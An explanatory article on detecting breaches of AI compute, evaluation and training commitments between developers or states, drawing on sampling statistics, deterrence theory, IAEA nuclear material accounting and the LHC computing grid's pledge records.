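# Detecting breaches of shared compute, evaluation and training commitments between parties

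## What the parties promise and what counts as detecting a breach

Verifying an AI commitment means finding out whether a company or state has kept a promise to restrain its AI work. In the simplest case, two developers agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and each tells the other every quarter that it has stayed below the limit. Then one releases a model that seems too capable to have been trained within the limit, and the other suspects a larger training run. The suspicion may be right, or the model may owe its quality to a better method or better data, which the agreement doesn't forbid. To find out, the suspicious developer needs evidence about computations that ran on its rival's machines and left few traces except files the rival controls.

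### The computing terms

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, the developer runs example text through it, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Any computation that produces or changes weights in this way is a training run. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. The *Summary* of verification mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, points out that most chips that can do inference can also train. A developer's statement that its chips only serve customers therefore needs checking.

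Compute is the processing that chips do. The two developers count it in FLOP, floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The other common unit is the chip-hour, which can be converted to FLOP using the chip's speed. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ needs about 28 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 10,000 such chips. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a count of chips and hours at full speed gives only an upper bound on the operations performed.

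During a long training run, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A series of checkpoints shows how the model developed. Checkpoints are also among the most valuable files a company owns, and it will not hand them to a competitor.

A hash commitment gets around part of that difficulty. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight in a checkpoint gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same one. The developer hands over the string now and keeps the file. If a dispute arises later, it shows the file to an inspector, who recomputes the string and compares the two. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, also mix a secret random value into each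 item before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise guess the contents and hash the guess to check it. A match proves that the developer has not changed the file since handing over the string. It does not prove that the file was accurate to begin with, because a developer could commit to a forged log and later show the inspector that same log.

### Three kinds of promise

The ceiling in the example is one of several kinds of promises about how much compute a party uses and what it uses the compute for. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026) use such reports as the basis for a plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to move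 compute away from research that makes models more capable, and they estimate the effect of a 15% cap.

A party breaches a ceiling by training past it, perhaps under several names so that no single record exceeds the limit. It breaches a cap on compute for a particular purpose by recording chip-hours in the wrong category, such as by listing research as customer service. The parties may then disagree as much about what the categories mean as about what the compute was used for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work to escape such a cap, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave out real capabilities research.

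Other promises concern which tests a model undergoes and who carries them out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies that signed the Trump administration's AI accord agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The most obvious breach is failing to run a promised test or to let an auditor in. A less obvious one is submitting a weaker model for testing than the one in use, which breaks the promise even if the test report is accurate. MIRI proposes to prevent this by checking that the tested model and the model in use have identical weights.

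Parties can also promise not to train a given model, not to train before a given date, or not to train on given data. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next flagship model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Starting the big run early would be a breach, and the obvious way to hide it would be to present it as a set of small permitted experiments. If the promise concerns data, the breach can show up in the finished model. For example, a model trained on the questions of a shared test scores above its real ability, an effect known as contamination.

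Some proposed promises are still too vague for anyone to detect a breach. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits on AI development that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reported that Pachocki based the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but gave no initial limit and no start date. He also did not settle who would verify the limits, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

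Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens, the fragments that models read, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose, for example, that two models predict a passage equally well, each accumulating 100 units of error over the whole of it. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their errors per token are 0.77 and 0.63, so a limit of 0.7 would put only one of them in breach. Pachocki did write of perplexity "and other measurements", which leaves room for a fix, but until the parties agree on one, neither has a definite limit to violate.

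### Declared and undeclared use

The prover is the party whose conduct is in question and who supplies evidence of compliance. The verifier is the party that checks the evidence, or an agent acting for that party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, borrows both terms from computer security. A prover can be a company or a government, and a verifier can be a government body or a neutral third party. In the two-developer case, each developer is both prover and verifier.

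In the scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues, the prover reports which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it ran on them, preferably using technology that keeps the report's contents confidential. A declared workload is a computation in that report. The scheme divides the verifier's job into four questions, illustrated here with the suspected developer, which has declared a single run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations at one data centre.

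Detecting a breach can involve four questions. The first is whether the declared computation took place as described, with the declared code and data, and produced the declared model. Re-execution, which means running part of the declared computation again, is one way to check this. The second is whether the declared run was permitted. A true report can describe a forbidden act, and Baker and colleagues allow for a prover that reports its breach openly and hopes nobody notices. The third is whether the same data centre also ran anything that the developer left out of its report. The fourth is whether the developer has chips at a site it never declared.

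If the verifier can answer all four questions satisfactorily, then logically the prover cannot have broken the rule with large-scale compute. In practice each answer is uncertain, and some uncertainties are easier to exploit than others. A careful cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a verifier that would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden sites has a detection rate of about 20% against such a prover. A prover can also split its cheating across routes. For example, two undeclared runs of 6 × 10²⁵, one in a known data centre and one in a hidden one, each stay under the limit but together exceed it if the developer can combine the results. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each question at half the overall limit.

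The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise, and looking for small violations would mean intruding on far more ordinary computing. An agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, so a prover gains nothing by refusing and leaving the verifier uninformed.

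### Spot checks and what they can catch

A verifier can raise a false alarm, signalling a breach when there was none, or miss a breach that did occur. Wasil and colleagues use "verify" to mean being able to detect non-compliance. They ask that detection be reliable enough that few breaches go unnoticed, and early enough that the violator has not yet gained a meaningful advantage.

How reliable can it be if the verifier cannot examine everything? Suppose the suspected developer hands over 10,000 records of past workloads and the verifier has time for a few hundred. Let p be the share of records that are false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − p. If the verifier picks n records independently, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one false record is what remains:

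1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Those 300 checks work as well on ten million records as on 10,000 if the same share is false. The verifier needs more checks when false records are rarer. If only one record in a thousand is false, 300 checks succeed 26% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

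The arithmetic rests on three conditions, and a dishonest prover will attack whichever is weakest.

The choice of which records to check must be random, and the prover must not know it before fixing the records. Karamuk and colleagues have the data holder register hash commitments to every item with several independent servers. A public randomness beacon, a network that issues an unpredictable number every three seconds, then determines which items the holder must open. A holder can still cheat if it can secretly register many versions of the same data and show only the one with the luckiest draw. In their example of 1,000 items with ten bad ones and a 10% sample, five hidden attempts raise the holder's chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. They therefore allow only one commitment per agreed name, and count a selected item as failed if the holder will not open it.

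Every record must also be in the pool, because sampling cannot find a computation that the prover never recorded. According to the paper, sampling can show the quality of the committed items but not that the prover left nothing out. The formula therefore applies only to declared workloads.

Finally, the check must be able to identify a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance that each check finds a false record drops from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 checks detect a breach 78% of the time.

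The verifier must also decide whether a "record" is a logged workload or a chip-hour, because the choice affects the chance of detecting a breach. On the website for their plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload with its chip-hours, and their illustrative entries range from less than one chip-hour to 96,000. A forbidden training run could be a single line among 10,000, in which case a random sample of 300 lines would have about a 3% chance of including it. If the verifier samples chip-hours at random instead, and the run used a tenth of all the compute, 30 draws have a 96% chance of finding it.

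The same formula applies to false alarms, where it works against the verifier. Suppose an honest record fails the check one time in a hundred because of a lost file or a harmless numerical difference. Over 300 checks, an honest developer then has a 95% chance of at least one failure. A single failed check is a reason to look again, and deciding how strongly it indicates a breach is a separate step.

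### The cheat who fears discovery

A verifier can be useful even if its chance of detecting a breach is well below 95%, provided the prover minds being found out. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) call such a party a covert adversary, one who will cheat in any way available but does not want to be caught. They observed that cryptographers had mostly designed for two other types of adversary: the semi-honest, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious, who may do anything. Protection against malicious adversaries is stronger but less efficient than protection against semi-honest ones, and the covert adversary falls between the two. They thought this description fit companies, politicians and diplomats rather well.

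Aumann and Lindell's definition includes a deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability q, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × q. Cheating may still succeed, but tolerating that makes the protection much more efficient. In one of their protocols, one side prepares several scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens all but one to check that they are sound. Three copies, together with a similar precaution for the inputs, give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten give about nine tenths.

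Whether such odds deter anyone depends on the stakes. Write D for the chance of detection, C for what detection costs the cheat, and G for the gain from cheating. If the cheat keeps its gain even after discovery, it can expect G − D × C, and cheating stops paying once

D × C > G

The penalty must exceed ten times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, but only needs to be slightly larger than the gain if the chance is 95%. If discovery also takes the gain away, the penalty can be somewhat smaller. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on false reporting in supply chains, gives this condition as C > G × (1 − D)/D, where C is the penalty, G is the gain and D is the chance of detection. Karamuk and colleagues derive an equivalent condition, with a sanction of nine times the gain at 10% and nineteen times at 5%. For training limits, the stricter condition is safer, because a developer caught with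 an oversized model still has the model, and the verifier would need some way to confirm that every copy was gone.

These relations assume a party that weighs average outcomes and cheats once. *ECO/CPO-DAG* notes that repeated dealings and a dislike of risk strengthen deterrence, while a gain that extends beyond the single transaction weakens it. Such a gain is the troubling case here, because a government that expects a lasting military advantage from one forbidden training run may value G so highly that no sanction its rivals can bear to impose would outweigh it. That government is then no longer a covert adversary in any useful sense. Early detection still helps, because a run that the verifier discovers in its second week has yielded much less than a finished model.

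The size of C also depends on who else believes the accusation. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a stronger form of covert security, with public verifiability, in which an honest party that catches a cheat can also produce a certificate that convinces outsiders without revealing the honest parties' private data. Without something similar, the suspicious developer may know that its rival trained past the limit but be able to impose only the penalties it can carry out alone, such as abandoning the limit too.

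## Nuclear material accounting and how computing differs from a physical resource

Governments have decades of practice in checking one another's promises about plutonium and uranium, and proposals for monitoring AI often start from that example. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. The state is the prover, which declares its material and gives inspectors access. The agency is the verifier, which has to find out whether the declared material is still there and whether the state left anything out.

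### The material balance

Inspectors start with the books. At the beginning of an accounting period, usually a year, a plant's operator measures all the nuclear material in a defined area. It records everything that enters and leaves, and at the end of the period it measures the stock again. In its 2022 safeguards glossary the IAEA gives the resulting equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the opening stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the measured closing stock. A plant that opens with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should have 110 kg left. If the measured closing stock is 108 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

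How worrying a nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) is depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies are separate objects that an inspector can identify and count, so their MUF should be exactly zero, and any other result means a bookkeeping mistake or a missing assembly. When plutonium is in a liquid or powder, every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment, so the accounts of a plant that has diverted nothing will still almost never balance to zero. In some years the plant will appear to have gained plutonium.

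The agency therefore needs to know how large a loss matters, and it uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for material lost during manufacture, so they are not the minimum a bomb physically needs.

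Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must detect missing material. The IAEA's 2001 glossary estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, while plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel would take one to three months. The agency's detection goals roughly matched these times: one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for material that first needs further enrichment or irradiation. The goals could be longer in states where the agency had concluded that nothing was undeclared. For its statistical tests, the agency aimed for a 90% chance of detection where it wanted high assurance and 20% where low assurance was enough, with false alarms at 5% or less. Wasil and colleagues also call for AI verification to be reliable and fast, but there are no accepted figures for how reliable or how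 fast it should be under an AI agreement.

A state that wants 8 kg of plutonium can take it all at once or a few grams at a time. To hide the loss, it can falsify shipping records, replace real items with dummies, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors visit. At a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, it can also keep the theft smaller than the measurement error.

### When the error is larger than a bomb's worth

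A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Japan built one at Rokkasho, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, puts 8 kg at about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through the plant annually, so the annual total would be about 8,000 kg. The agency's 2022 glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant's balance. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each.

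That 80 kg is a standard deviation, a typical size for the error, and the loss needed to trigger a reliable alarm is larger still. Suppose the agency wants an honest plant to set off the alarm only 5% of the time. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, it must place the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. For a real loss to set off the alarm 95% of the time, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above that. The smallest loss that the balance can reliably detect is therefore

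3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

In a 1990 analysis that Lyman revisits, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho, more than 30 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists and was a critic of the agency, but the difficulty isn't disputed. PNNL, a US national laboratory, acknowledges that the agency's detection goals were hard to meet at Barnwell, a US plant built in the late 1970s, because of the plant's throughput and measurement capability.

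One remedy is to close the balance more often. In a week, Rokkasho at full capacity would handle about 154 kg of plutonium. One per cent of that is 1.5 kg, and the reliably detectable loss falls to about 5 kg, ignoring the error in measuring what is still inside the plant. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while they are in use, a method called near-real-time accountancy. It helps most against a sudden theft. If someone removes 150 grams a week, each week's loss is far below the weekly threshold, and inspectors must add up many weeks of measurements, with their errors, to see a trend.

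Nuclear material accounting can fall far short in practice, as it did at the British plant Thorp. In 2001 the plant's operator and European inspectors described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. In 2005 the operator disclosed that a pipe had leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and that the loss had gone unnoticed for about eight months. The agency's detection goal for separated plutonium was one month. Accounting staff missed that goal even though the plutonium never left the plant and nobody was hiding it, but they did notice the discrepancy before the safety instruments detected it.

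An imbalance can also take years to explain. At a fuel fabrication plant in Tokai, Japan, 69 kg of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. The operator thought it had stuck to the insides of the glove boxes, the enclosed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. Its measurements of the residue were uncertain by about 15%, or 10 kg, so even if the operator was right, the agency could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The agency wanted the cabinets cut open, and the operator resisted until the discrepancy became public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 it had recovered enough plutonium to bring the unexplained amount below 10 kg.

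### Seals, cameras and samples

Because the balance alone is too coarse, the agency also tries to keep track of material between measurements. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it. Some seals carry unique markings that an inspector checks on the next visit, while others contain electronics that log every opening. Cameras record what happens when no inspector is present, and radiation detectors register material passing through a doorway. If the seal on a store of plutonium is intact, the inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, so the agency measures the contents to find out whether any material is missing.

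CNIC's *Data*, a note by a Japanese citizens' group, records that the Japanese government has answered worries about measurement error by pointing to seals and surveillance. This answer is reasonable, but these measures need the operator's help. Lyman notes that the team behind Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success above all to full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator. A verifier that suspects cheating cannot count on such cooperation.

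Inspectors also take samples. In destructive analysis, a laboratory dissolves a little of the material and measures how much plutonium or uranium it contains and in which isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons. The operator's laboratory at Rokkasho analyses thousands of samples, according to *Technical Review of Operator’s Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014). Inspectors also take swipe samples by wiping surfaces with very clean cloth. A laboratory then examines the particles the cloth picks up, some only a few thousandths of a millimetre across. These particles give little information about quantity, but they help inspectors test whether a state has told the truth about what it did.

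### North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. It said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives the declared amount as about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste and the insides of the glove boxes.

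Swipes from the glove boxes could show when the plutonium had been purified. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in a little over 14 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241. After two years there are about 10, and after three about 16. The ratios in the swipes indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only one.

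The waste did not match the declared plutonium either. If both had come from the same fuel rods, the plutonium left in the waste should have had the same mix of isotopes as the declared plutonium, but its share of plutonium-240 was different. Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in April 1993 that the two were like gloves that didn't match. There had to be both waste and plutonium that North Korea had not declared. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, which again meant more plutonium.

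None of this showed how much was missing, because a gram and a kilogram from the same fuel have the same isotope ratios. Inspectors thought North Korea might have processed extra fuel from an old research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or taken more rods from the Yongbyon reactor and obtained several kilograms. North Korea said that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought there might be an explanation for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box measurements.

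The missing waste could have shown how much plutonium had been produced. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite photographs supplied by the United States showed two probable waste stores near the plant, disguised with earth and plants. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen an ordinary one-storey building. Earlier photographs showed that it also had a lower storey, which had since been buried.

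The agency formally asked to inspect both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board found the country in non-compliance. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) cites the refusals of access as the grounds, so the board did not need to establish how much plutonium was missing.

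A year later the agency lost a second chance to find out, when North Korea quickly unloaded the Yongbyon reactor and would not let inspectors select fuel rods from known positions in the core. Those rods could have revealed whether the original fuel was still in place. The agency had needed only about two months to find that North Korea's initial report was inconsistent, but it still could not verify the report at the end of 1995, as *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts.

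### Two missiles that looked alike

Inspectors have also used radiation to tell a forbidden weapon from a permitted one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says the two shared a first stage, the lowest section of the rocket, so inspectors could not use that part to tell them apart. Instead, they measured the neutrons that passed from each missile's warhead through its casing, and the readings differed between the two missiles.

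Inspectors in both countries relied on physical properties that the other side could not change. A model's weights have no comparable property that shows whether its training broke a limit. Help Net Security writes that software leaves nothing to weigh or count, but the computing behind it leaves a measurable footprint.

### Where the comparison with computing fails

The two developers from the earlier example, who promised to train nothing above 10²⁶ operations, could try to copy the material balance. They would count the chips at a site, multiply by the hours in a quarter, and subtract the declared workloads and idle time. Any remaining chip-hours would be unaccounted for.

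A calculation of compute use has no opening or closing stock, because nobody can store unused chip-hours or weigh used ones. The operator at Tokai could open its equipment and recover the missing plutonium. If 20 million chip-hours are missing from a developer's records, there is no material to recover, and the verifier has to reconstruct what happened from logs, power readings or the resulting model.

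The error also grows with the size of the site, as it does at Rokkasho. A site with 10,000 chips has about 22 million chip-hours per quarter, so a 1% error is 220,000 chip-hours, less than a hundredth of the 28 million that a forbidden run would need. At a site with a million chips, a 1% error is 22 million chip-hours, most of what a forbidden run would need. An error as low as 1% would be a good result, since the verifier must also decide how much of the declared idle time was really idle.

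A second difference is that a training cluster can run a forbidden computation with every chip in place. Civil plutonium can also be used in weapons, but the state is complying as long as the plutonium stays under an intact seal. Sealing a cluster would help only if the parties had agreed to switch it off.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why this makes agreements harder. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector must look into a legitimate business to find out which. The article places AI clusters between the two because they are large industrial installations, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military. To establish what a cluster ran, a monitor may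 want to see how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. That information also reveals how a laboratory works and how fast a country could mobilise its computing. Fear of espionage also affected the 1963 dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban needed.

Training produces a file, which can be copied without changing the original. Taking eight kilograms of plutonium from a store, by contrast, leaves a gap that a measurement might find. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights occupies two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. An inspector who finds the declared copy at the declared site learns nothing about other copies, so a material balance could not confirm that a developer had destroyed a forbidden model.

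A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The significant quantity for plutonium, by contrast, is 8 kg in both the 2001 and the 2022 glossaries. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match the model that a limit of 10²⁶ operations was meant to prevent by using 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of its allowance. A verifier would correctly report that nobody had broken the rule. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each revision.

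Finally, the party that uses the chips may be nowhere near them. Someone diverting plutonium has to carry it past a camera or a detector, but a developer can rent chips in another country and start a run from its own office, or spread the work across several providers. The War on the Rocks article treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a secret cluster. Each provider's records may be accurate but cover only part of the run. Someone has to combine records from several firms, perhaps under different governments, and establish that the same customer is behind them. The article proposes requiring cloud providers as well as laboratories to keep tamper-evident records.

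### Where computing is easier to check

Some evidence is easier to preserve in computing than in nuclear inspection. When North Korea emptied its reactor, the evidence from the arrangement of the fuel was permanently lost. If a developer has saved its code, data and checkpoints, its training run can still be re-executed. Each repeat takes computing time but leaves the evidence intact, whereas destructive analysis of nuclear material consumes the sample.

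Computing records can also be harder to revise. North Korea attributed the odd waste to an experiment 17 years earlier but had few operating records to support this. Weekly hash commitments would stop a developer from changing its logs to fit what inspectors had already found, but not from leaving a secret run out of them.

A log can give the exact number of training steps and the size of each, whereas the plutonium in a tank of solution can only be measured approximately. An honest rerun of the training may still give slightly different results, because chips do not always round their arithmetic in the same order, but the count of declared operations needs no 1% allowance for measurement error. The uncertainty is whether the log is true and complete.

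Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration by comparing plutonium and waste from the same process, whose isotopes should have been consistent. A similar check applies to computing. A training run draws electricity, produces heat and sends data between chips, so a developer that falsifies its log must make it consistent with all three. This check is weaker than the isotope comparison because many different computations use similar amounts of power, and the developer may control the meters unless the verifier installs its own.

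The chips themselves are physical objects, so an inspector can count them just as she counts fuel assemblies. The number delivered minus the number removed should exactly equal the number present. Big sites are hard to hide because the chips need buildings, cooling and a large electricity supply, though finding undeclared chips is a separate task. If an inspector verifies that one of the two developers had only 2,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier at a site, that site would have needed at least about 19 months to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations.

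## Shared computing pools and members who deliver less than they pledged

Particle physicists have kept records of promised computing since the 2000s. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN produces more data than one institute could process, so institutes around the world share the work through the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG). CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre that takes part, reports that the grid has 167 sites in 42 countries and more than a million processor cores. Grid members promise to supply at least a certain amount of computing, whereas the two developers in the earlier example promised to use at most a certain amount. A grid member's shortfall may leave physicists waiting for results, which gives them a reason to complain, but a developer that exceeds its limit keeps nobody waiting.

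### How members state a pledge

Countries join the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) by signing a memorandum of understanding. Spain signed in 2007 and contributes 5% of the computing that three of the four LHC experiments use at centres outside CERN. Each year the experiments (ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb) estimate their needs, and an expert panel, the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group, recommends how much the members should provide. Members then enter their pledges of processors, disk and tape in a shared database. The deadline for 2027 pledges was 14 September 2026, according to WLCG's management board. When some members wanted to raise their 2023 pledges, WLCG noted that pledges could not be changed after the funding agencies had met in October 2022. Under that rule, a member cannot lower its pledge mid-year to match what it has delivered.

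Disk and tape capacity is easy to state in petabytes, but processing capacity is harder to state because a new core may do twice the work of an old one. The physicists rate each machine with a benchmark, a standard set of programs whose running speed gives a score. In 2009 they adopted HEP-SPEC06, on which a typical core scored about 10. *Using HEP experiment workflows for the benchmarking and accounting* (2020) calculated that the grid's total score of just over 5 million in 2017 came to roughly 500,000 cores. According to the same paper, sites use this score to find the cheapest machines that meet their pledge.

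A newer benchmark, HEPScore23, came out in April 2023. Its designers scaled it to match the old one on a reference machine so that sites could switch easily, and *HEPScore* (2023) says that sites need not measure their existing hardware again. The grid's totals therefore mix two kinds of score, which agree on the reference machine but not necessarily on others. The grid counts work in HS23-years, and one HS23-year is the work that a machine with a score of 1 does in a year. A thousand cores rated at 11.5 each supply 11,500 HS23-years if they run all year, and a site whose cores score 10 needs 1,150 of them to supply the same. AI chips are harder to convert to one unit, which complicates caps on research compute.

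### Pledged and delivered

The Scrutiny Group compares what it recommended, what members pledged and what the experiments used. *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group* (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2024) gives these figures for processors in 2023. Tier 1 consists of large national centres and Tier 2 of smaller ones.

| Thousand HS23-years, 2023 | Recommended | Pledged | Used | Used as share of pledge |
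|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE, at CERN | 541 | 541 | 660 | 122% |
| ALICE, Tier 1 | 572 | 506 | 446 | 88% |
| ALICE, Tier 2 | 592 | 567 | 555 | 98% |
| ATLAS, at CERN | 740 | 693 | 675 | 97% |
| ATLAS, Tier 1 | 1,430 | 1,462 | 1,613 | 110% |
| ATLAS, Tier 2 | 1,747 | 1,841 | 3,457 | 188% |

ALICE's Tier 1 centres fell 12% short of their pledge in the accounts, but ALICE also needed less computing from them. The collider had recorded few lead-ion collisions in 2022, so there was less data to process. Because the accounts measure use, they don't distinguish a working machine that sat idle from one that the member never bought. To tell the two apart, a reviewer also needs to know what each site had installed and whether it was working.

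The figures come from the grid's accounting records, which the experiments adjust. The Scrutiny Group sometimes examines the records and has found the experiments' numbers accurate. A year earlier, CERN (2023) reported that those numbers were better than the group's independent assessment from online records. The experiments receive the computing that the sites supply, so their figures are a partial check on the sites, though both want the same research to succeed. Errors still get through, as when Allton and colleagues put ATLAS's total pledge at 4,266 thousand HS23-years in their text and 3,996 thousand in their table, a gap of about 7%.

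Two records of the same work can differ by much more. The United States supplies ALICE with computing from national laboratories at Oak Ridge and Berkeley, each of which owed 58,400 HS23 of capacity, or 43.45 million HS23-hours over a 31-day month. Chakaberia's *ALICE-USA Computing Project Status Report* (2026) gives one month's deliveries from two sources. The two laboratories together supplied 166% of what they owed according to ALICE's own monitoring system, and 426% according to the grid's accounts.

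The slides include no explanation for the difference, but almost all of it comes from Berkeley, where the grid's count of core-hours was 3.1 times ALICE's. An ALICE-USA (2025) table from the previous September has nearly the same ratio. Such a steady ratio suggests that the two systems count different things, not that somebody lost or invented records. The laboratories met their pledge on either count, since both totals were comfortably over 100%. But if the parties had agreed on a ceiling of 200%, the laboratories would have been in breach according to only one of the two records.

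The national total also hid a shortfall at Oak Ridge, which had delivered only 76% or 80% of its half, depending on the record. At Berkeley, by ALICE's count, the dedicated machines supplied about 54%, and most of the surplus came from Lawrencium, a cluster that ALICE uses when it has room. Testing only a country's total would reveal no problem here, though this mattered little to the physicists because the work got done.

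### What happens to a member that falls short

The consequences of falling short are mild. The Scrutiny Group can draw attention to apparent underfunding, but under the rules CERN quoted in 2017, negotiating with members is not its job. If there isn't enough computing, a scientific committee can make the experiments reduce or prioritize their requests. The review board above the group is made up of the funding agencies themselves, so an agency that has fallen short answers to other agencies, any of which may need the same leniency next year.

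Reviewers scrutinise what the experiments request as closely as what members supply. In spring 2026 the review board halved the planned disk increases for CMS and ALICE. *第62回 LHC RRB 報告* (2026), notes on the April meetings from the Japanese laboratory KEK, records that the Scrutiny Group also wanted the experiments to track processor time wasted on failed jobs. By June the scientific committee was asking for concrete ways to narrow the gaps between what the experiments need, what members pledge and what members install.

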